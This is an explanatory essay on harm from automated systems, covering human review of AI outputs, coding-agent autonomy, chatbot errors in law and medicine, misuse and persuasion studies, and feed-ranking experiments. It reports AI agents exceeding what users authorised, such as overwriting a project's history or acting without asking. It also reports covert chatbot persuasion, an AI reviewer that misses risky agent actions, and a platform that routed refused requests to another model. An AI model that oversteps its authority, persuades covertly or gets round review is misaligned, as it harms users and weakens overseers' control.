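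The British English-test scandal is a common example, though most summaries oversimplify it. In Hoffmann's account, voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and human reviewers accepted too many of its decisions. Hoffmann blames automation bias, the tendency to see a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the machine's initial answer.

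The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives different numbers. The software flagged 88% of the 66,471 tests taken worldwide. Two trained listeners then independently checked each flagged recording. The testing company, ETS, reported that they confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the other 42%, in which they had at least some doubt. The 97% figure is the share of UK tests that ETS eventually classed as invalid (58%) or questionable (39%).

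The reviewers rejected two matches in five, so they weren't simply agreeing with the software. But nobody knows how many false matches they accepted, because ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before and ran no pilot or control group. Two experts gave estimates without knowing how well the reviewers had performed. One, for the National Union of Students, suggested that human checks of this kind could be wrong up to 30% of the time. The other, for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, estimated that far fewer than 1% of people had been wrongly identified. That estimate assumed a 2% error rate for the software, which came from a pilot on a different test.

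The Home Office's oversight was weaker than the listeners'. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office revoked visas for two years before asking an independent expert to assess the method. It had sent five civil servants to the United States to listen to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. It also failed to investigate odd results. In 100 of the speaking tests that ETS declared invalid, the supposed professional stand-in had scored below the level required for study in the UK. The Home Office suggested that such scores were high enough for some other visas.

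Organised cheating certainly took place, and courts had convicted 25 people by 2019. The government cancelled or refused permission to stay in more than 40,000 cases, according to the High Court judgment in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (Williams, 2026). Judges have disagreed about the evidence against individuals. An immigration tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the government's evidence in 2016, but in 2022 different judges on the same tribunal, who had more evidence before them, called it "amply sufficient". The case is therefore weak evidence that the listeners suffered from automation bias, but much better evidence that an organisation can have two people check every flagged result and still not know what share of the errors they catch.

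People sometimes suspect an error but have good reasons not to overrule a system. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a program that gives American patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Its maker tells doctors that the score should only inform their decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with severe pain have struggled to get medicine they need.

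#### Watching a machine that usually works

Driver assistance puts the driver on the loop. The car steers and brakes, and the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. People are bad at this because it is hard to keep watching a machine that almost never needs intervention. The US road-safety regulator calls the problem automation complacency and, Hoffmann reports, found that manufacturers' design choices were partly to blame. In the crashes where the software returned control less than a second before impact, even an attentive driver had almost no chance to react.

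Hsu and colleagues expect similar problems with agents in banks. They cite research going back decades which found that people who monitor a competent automated system become slow and disengaged. Better software could therefore lower both p and c. Users may also misunderstand when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a study by Shome and colleagues described in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026).

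More autonomy can be safer. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without human approval but has a well-tested way to halt safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive person to intervene.

#### Approving by habit

Claude Code normally asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

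The 93% acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. If one action in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of actions, and someone who clicked "approve" without reading would accept 100%. Their acceptance rates differ by only one percentage point, even though c is 1 for the perfect reviewer and 0 for the person who doesn't read.

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring c directly. A company would occasionally insert a proposed action that is clearly wrong, block it from taking effect, and record whether the reviewer rejected it. They would also look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If the logs showed that reviewers were approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

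Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which another AI model decides whether to allow the riskier actions. Searching for text or editing a file inside the project doesn't need review. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user.

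Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

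A miss rate of 17% means that c is 0.83. If the shop in the earlier example used such a reviewer for its 2,000 daily refunds, the expected harm would fall from £1,400 to £340 a day. But 52 actions are a small sample, and the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 10% and 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise switch off approval altogether, and advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

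### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which measured how long Claude Code works alone, also examined agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which those companies' software uses to access Claude. It used Claude to rate each call in context for risk and autonomy, both from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings in each group.

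About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in this sample, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Reversible actions can also do lasting harm if nobody notices the problem in time to reverse them.

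People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic offers two likely reasons: approving every step is impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If so, n rises and c falls on the same tasks, as they did when the shop stopped approving refunds.

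The API data do not show how individual users change over time, so Anthropic studied that in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

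Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval for every action. The data support the claim that supervision changes, but they don't show that people who supervise this way catch the dangerous errors. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions might also rise because experienced users attempt harder tasks.

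Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It can pause this way even when the user isn't watching, but only if the model recognises that it is unsure, so a model that is confidently wrong will carry on without asking.

When Anthropic plotted the groups of API calls by average risk and autonomy, it found few that scored high on both. The riskiest examples it lists include hidden code for stealing passwords to online services, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of these calls were security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though the owner of the money might rate the risk higher.

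People may be keeping autonomous agents away from dangerous work, or they may not have started using them for it yet. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic expects more high-risk, highly autonomous activity as agents spread to other industries. Its method would also miss some of the activity that already exists, because it left out groups with too few calls or customers, and because averaging can hide a dangerous action among many harmless ones.

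The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no person. The figures may also miss some human involvement, since a customer's staff could review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it mixes real work with tests. It counts calls rather than agents, so a coding job with hundreds of small edits weighs far more than an agent that makes one large payment.

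People have since started using coding agents much more. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That growth in n means more harm unless p falls or c rises to match.

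## Generative content tools: from prompt to a person's action

When a user types a prompt into a chatbot without tools, the model produces text or a picture and the system stops. It can't delete a database, for example. For anything else to happen, somebody has to believe the output, use it or pass it on.

Many people think this arrangement is the safest possible, and some risk schemes treat it that way. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, an article for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six levels of autonomy. He puts systems that only inform people at Level 0 and calls their risk "minimal because the AI has no action capability". He offers the scheme as a draft for discussion and notes that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk.

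In the formula for expected harm, the reader of the output now replaces the clerk who approved refunds. The chance of catching an error, c, depends on whether the reader notices that something is wrong before acting, and the loss, L, depends on what they do if they don't notice.

### Errors that people rely on

When a lawyer asks a language model for court decisions that support an argument, the model can produce a citation that looks right in every detail but refers to a case that doesn't exist. If the lawyer trusts the citation, they paste it into a brief. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

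Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings. It contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. With a few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed.

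The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 from October to late November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Part of the decline may be a delay in finding cases. Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin probably found the other 200 or so later. He may find more from recent months too.

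AI use has not fallen. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while detected cases fall, the tools may be inventing fewer citations, lawyers may be catching more of them before filing, or the errors may have become harder to see. Tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up, or rely on decisions that another court has set aside. The cases cited in such a brief are real, so checking that they exist won't reveal the mistake.

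The same kind of error has had very different consequences. In April 2026, a federal court in North Carolina only warned a self-represented litigant who had cited nine invented cases. A week later, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case because of two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used the AI material. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. An appeals court in Iowa treated a self-represented litigant's arguments as abandoned because no valid authority supported them.

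The harm therefore depended less on the number of errors than on who relied on them. A judge's mistake becomes an order that other people must obey, whereas a litigant's mostly hurts the litigant. Catching errors also costs money. An Alabama court ordered one lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel spent dealing with AI fabrications, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

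#### Medical advice at home

Courts are unusually good at catching invented citations because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes and the judge can look up each cited case. A person who asks a chatbot about their health at home usually has no one else looking for mistakes or checking the answer.

In August 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man with bromism, or bromide poisoning. He had wanted to cut table salt from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, believed he could replace it with sodium bromide, which he bought online. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and that he became psychotic and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his chat logs, so they couldn't establish what he had asked or how ChatGPT had responded.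 *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

One patient's case can't show how often this happens. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a controlled test with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

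When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, and many users then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

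A developer who tested only the model would have estimated an error rate of about 5% on this task, but the rate for people using it was above 65%. The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a more recent evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergency cases. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to become less urgent when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

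### Misuse: images, fraud and propaganda

A user who wants a harmful output has no reason to catch it, so only the developer's safeguards or the people who later receive the material can.

Anybody with a photo of a classmate and an image generator can make a fake nude, and the damage to the classmate usually starts when the picture circulates. Normally the user has to share the picture separately. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to undress women in photos the women had posted on the social network X. Grok replied publicly from its own X account, so a single request both made the image and published it, often directly under the woman's own post. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and X restricted the editing of pictures of real people. The image model could have produced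 the same pictures in a private chat, but somebody would have had to decide to post them.

Sexual images of children count as harm as soon as they are made, even if they never circulate. British law makes it a crime to create or possess realistic ones, whatever tool produced them.

Fraud and propaganda, by contrast, fail unless a victim pays or a reader believes the message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Its propaganda cases are more detailed and show how much these operations depend on having an audience.

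Anthropic traced one influence operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news websites, under the names of made-up journalists. It sometimes rewrote the same real story with opposite political slants for different countries. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic placed the operation in category two of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from one to six by how far they spread.

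A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, reached category four with a much simpler setup. The operator used Claude to write scripts and posts that favoured Russia and attacked France, and a local FM station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast the material daily as if its own journalists had produced it. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

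The two operations used the same kind of model to produce similar text. The French agency produced it for websites that almost nobody read, whereas the operator in Bangui had a radio station with listeners. In a third case, which falls between them, several people working for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor. The pieces that Anthropic could match to published versions ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy read on air.

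These are hand-picked cases involving one company's models, and Anthropic acknowledges that they aren't typical misuse. Readership was low partly because Anthropic shut some operations down before they could build an audience. Nobody measured whether the radio listeners changed their minds, so the size of that audience doesn't prove harm.

### What the conversation itself does

Experiments on persuasion do measure that, at least for one-to-one conversations. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale before and after talking to a model instructed to change their view. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

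The strongest model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points on average, in conversations that typically lasted nine minutes. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Capability explained less of the effect than one might expect. Across all models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a scoring model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. The most persuasive instruction told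 models to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, because stating an opinion on a questionnaire commits them to nothing. Some of the 14,779 participants first talked to a model that urged them to sign, and the others chatted about a neutral subject. Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

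Giving people information about the issue was the chatbot's best strategy for changing their minds but the worst of the eight tested for getting them to sign a petition. Even so, it raised signing by 16 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign could use a chatbot to mobilise its own side without converting any opponents. A study that measured only attitudes would mostly miss this. Signing a petition is easy, however, so these results are little evidence of whether a chatbot could talk somebody into something more demanding.

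#### Few people ask to be persuaded

All of these participants were paid to discuss politics with an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant throughout and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

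Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (the typical spread of answers within a group). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

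The covert campaign failed mainly because basic income rarely came up in conversation. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but the subject came up in only two or three per person over the whole eight weeks. For 40% of the covert group it never came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Covert persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media, and an assistant secretly instructed to praise it shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations.

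A company could make its chatbot raise a favoured topic more often, but users tend to notice. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots persuade people much less in ordinary use than in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about an election campaign, when many voters might ask a chatbot about the candidates.

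#### Companions and self-harm

A chatbot has many opportunities to give a harmful reply when a user brings up the same subject every night. People confide in chatbots unprompted about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a person in a crisis will have difficulty noticing that a reply is dangerous.

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in such conversations, died by suicide. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several of the other families who had brought similar cases. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided how far the chatbot had contributed to the death of Garcia's son. That would have been hard to establish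 anyway, since a lonely teenager may both seek out a chatbot and be at higher risk of suicide without one.

### Whether informing people carries minimal risk

Reavis is right that a human step removes a lot of harm. Judges catch invented cases, most propaganda in Anthropic's report found few readers, and covert persuasion barely worked. But this protection depends on the particular people and setting, so it can't be assumed for every system at Level 0. The man with bromism spent three weeks in hospital after using a chatbot that could only answer, while PocketOS recovered its data after its coding agent acted without asking anyone. Two cases can't show which kind of system is worse on average, but they show that the less autonomous one can do more serious damage.

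The total harm also depends on how many people read the output. An agent's mistake usually affects the systems it is connected to, while a chatbot may give the same bad advice to everyone who asks a similar question. Each reader who follows the advice adds to the harm, and none of them can see that others received it too.

Level 0 fits worst where information could contribute to a very large loss. Anthropic describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that might lead to medicines or to weapons. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker models, which Anthropic judged had helped mainly with clerical tasks. In another case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant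 application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people meant harm, or regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The cases involve trained scientists with access to laboratories, so they show little about how much a chatbot would help a novice. Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, but it doesn't give the same assurance about its newer models. Those have stricter filters on biological questions, even though they only provide information and a person would have to do the laboratory work.

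#### The argument about added harm

A defender of Level 0 could reply that most of this harm would have happened anyway. People found bad medical advice on the internet long before chatbots, and governments have always had propagandists. On this view, a chatbot is responsible only for the difference it makes:

added harm = harm with the tool − harm without it

Anthropic uses a similar idea, "uplift", when it assesses misuse. The argument is sound, though limited, and it changes how some of the evidence should be read. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users usually chose the wrong course of action, but the control group did about equally badly, so the chatbots added no detectable harm on that measure. They did make people worse at naming relevant conditions, as the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

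Chatbots' effects on petition signing were similar to those of face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger, although the studies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared varied a great deal. A canvasser can speak to only one household at a time and expects to be paid. Even if a chatbot is no more persuasive per conversation, it could add harm by making many more conversations affordable, provided that people agree to have them. Similarly, Claude replaced a large staff of writers for the fake news sites but couldn't supply the readers.

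An average can also hide harm that a tool causes. If a chatbot leads some patients to go to hospital sooner and as many others to stay at home, the average shows no difference, but the second group is worse off.

The "without it" part of the subtraction has a more awkward problem, because the alternative to one chatbot is often another. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that evaded its regional restrictions and automatically sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Each developer could correctly say that its own refusal would prevent very little, because users can go elsewhere. If every developer reasoned that way, none would refuse, and their combined harm could be large even though each had added almost nothing.

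## Ranking and recommendation systems: from click to feed and back

The chatbot that covertly argued with its users about basic income had little effect, mainly because the subject rarely came up. A social media platform can put a subject in front of its users, because its ranking system determines which posts they see first. Similar systems rank search results, videos and products.

### From behaviour to score

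A typical feed works as a loop:

1. The platform records how people respond to posts: what they like, share, reply to or keep watching.
2. When someone opens the app, a model estimates how likely that person is to respond to each available post in each of these ways.
3. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, which the company has chosen, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
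4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
5. The company retrains the model on people's responses to those posts, and the loop starts again.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet, retweeting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

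With only two kinds of response, the score of a post for one user is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user could see either of two posts. In one, the local library announces longer opening hours. The user has a 10% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. The other insults the town's mayor, and the user has a 4% chance of liking it and a 5% chance of replying. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the library comes first:

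Library: 1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11

Insult: 1 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.09

The company then decides that it wants more conversation and raises the weight of a reply to 5:

Library: 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15

Insult: 1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.29

The insult now comes first, as it would with any reply weight above 1.5. The model and its predictions haven't changed, so the reversal comes entirely from the weight, which somebody at the company chose. A more capable model wouldn't prevent it, because the predictions in this example are already correct. The formula also gives a furious reply the same value as a grateful one.

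Retraining can make the change larger. Many people see the insult at the top of their feeds and some reply, but few scroll far enough to respond to the library's announcement. The platform therefore collects plenty of evidence that people reply to insults and little about how they respond to library announcements. Engineers can correct for some of this by showing a few posts in random positions. They have less control over how users behave. Milli and colleagues point out that users may learn to write posts that the ranking rewards, and that they tend to follow accounts they have seen in their feeds. Both would change which posts are available to rank.

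### Nobody approves a ranking

If a platform shows 150 posts a day to each of 100 million users, its ranking system fills 15 billion places a day. People couldn't approve each one, so the system has to act alone. Its access is unusually narrow, though. It can rank items, but it can't write a post, delete a database or spend anyone's money.

In the formula for expected harm, the number of actions (n) is therefore enormous and the loss from each one (L) is usually close to zero. The chance that someone catches a bad ranking (c) is also close to zero, because users see only one order. The chance that an action is harmful (p) has no clear meaning, as with students' overreliance on AI. A teenager might develop an eating disorder after seeing a thousand dieting videos in a year, but other teenagers may have watched the same videos without harm, and school, family and friends could also have contributed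 to the disorder.

Incident databases mostly miss such gradual harm, so researchers have to compare large groups of people instead.

### Harm from a ranker that works

Some harms from ranking are easier to trace. In an audit that Hoffmann describes, researchers searched Amazon for popular terms related to vaccines. The search engine ranked products containing misinformation, such as books of conspiracy theories, above products with accurate information. People who interacted with the misleading products then saw more of them on their home page and in their recommendations.

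Amazon's system worked as intended, promoting popular products that matched a customer's interests. Popularity is a reasonable guide to which phone charger someone will like, but a poor one to whether a book's medical claims are true. Hoffmann therefore classes the case as integration harm, where a working system doesn't suit its setting. The audit measured what Amazon displayed, not how many people bought the books or refused a vaccine because of them.

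Outsiders can also exploit a ranking system that is working as designed. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search put those pictures at the top of the results for that phrase. The search engine matched the words in a query to the words beside an image on a web page. No such product exists, so there were no genuine pictures to compete with the offensive ones, a situation known as a data void. The same trick would probably have failed for "baby stroller", because the offensive pictures would have had to outrank pictures of thousands of real products.

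Hoffmann treats this as misuse and considers highly autonomous ranking systems especially easy to exploit in this way. An editor reviewing the results before publication would have removed them at once, but a search engine can't have an editor review the results for every possible query.

In other cases, the company itself may intend the harm. Hoffmann mentions accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation systems to favour their own brands. On a platform with millions of customers, a small change to the ranking can cost competitors a great deal, and shoppers, who see only the final ranking, are unlikely to notice it.

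### What the feed experiments found

Four experiments have tested what feeds do to people's political views and feelings. They reach different conclusions, partly because they changed different things.

#### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes after three months (Guess et al., 2023). A related study changed how much people saw from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

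The participants had already been using ranked feeds, so the experiment could only show what happens when ranking stops. Many people still took the result as evidence that ranking has little political influence.

#### Comparing tweets one by one

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet. Comparing the sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

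The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, people also felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Time spent is therefore weak evidence that people want the political posts they see.

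One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the same tweets and got a feed with less anger and hostility. Almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Using hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets avoided most of this problem. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

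#### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2024, participants installed a browser extension that could reorder posts in their feeds before they appeared. A large language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or distrust of the other party's supporters. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

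The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension didn't change anyone's feed for the first three. It then moved hostile posts down for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. For others it added hostile posts that matched their politics, which increased their exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

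Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American society. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1 points for the warming effect. Oddly, a 91% cut in hostile posts and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. A few extra hostile posts could matter a lot, or the similarity could be chance.

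People also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but those effects had disappeared by the day after the experiment. Few participants could tell how the feed had changed. About three-quarters reported no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

Both halves of the experiment used the same language model to detect hostile posts. Moving these posts down the feed made people's feelings warmer, and moving them up made their feelings colder.

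#### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the independent experiments, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

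Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republicans' policy priorities, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They moved by 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policies and current events. The change was concentrated among Republicans and independents.

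Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. That group was three times as large, so a small sample can't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. It showed 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking than in those of people who had never switched.

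This makes the effect of ranking less reversible than the setting suggests, because turning it off doesn't undo the choices people made while it was on. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differed from everyone else in ways that the researchers couldn't measure and that made them react more strongly to ranking.

The shift of 0.12 standard deviations is larger than the covert chatbot's 0.034, but the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different opinions in different groups.

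#### Where the results conflict

The Facebook and Instagram results conflict less with those from X than they seem to, because both teams found that switching ranking off had no effect on attitudes. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested switching it on. The 2020 experiment therefore can't show whether ranking on Facebook or Instagram affected attitudes when people first encountered it.

The disagreement about polarisation is harder to explain. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party within a week of altering their feeds, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation in seven weeks, and the Meta study found none in up to three months. The results probably differ because Piccardi and colleagues made a much more targeted change. They removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, while the two feeds that Gauthier and colleagues compared were politically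 fairly similar, with conservative posts making up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. If this explanation is right, a ranking system can affect polarisation, even though Gauthier and colleagues detected no such effect from X's system in 2023.

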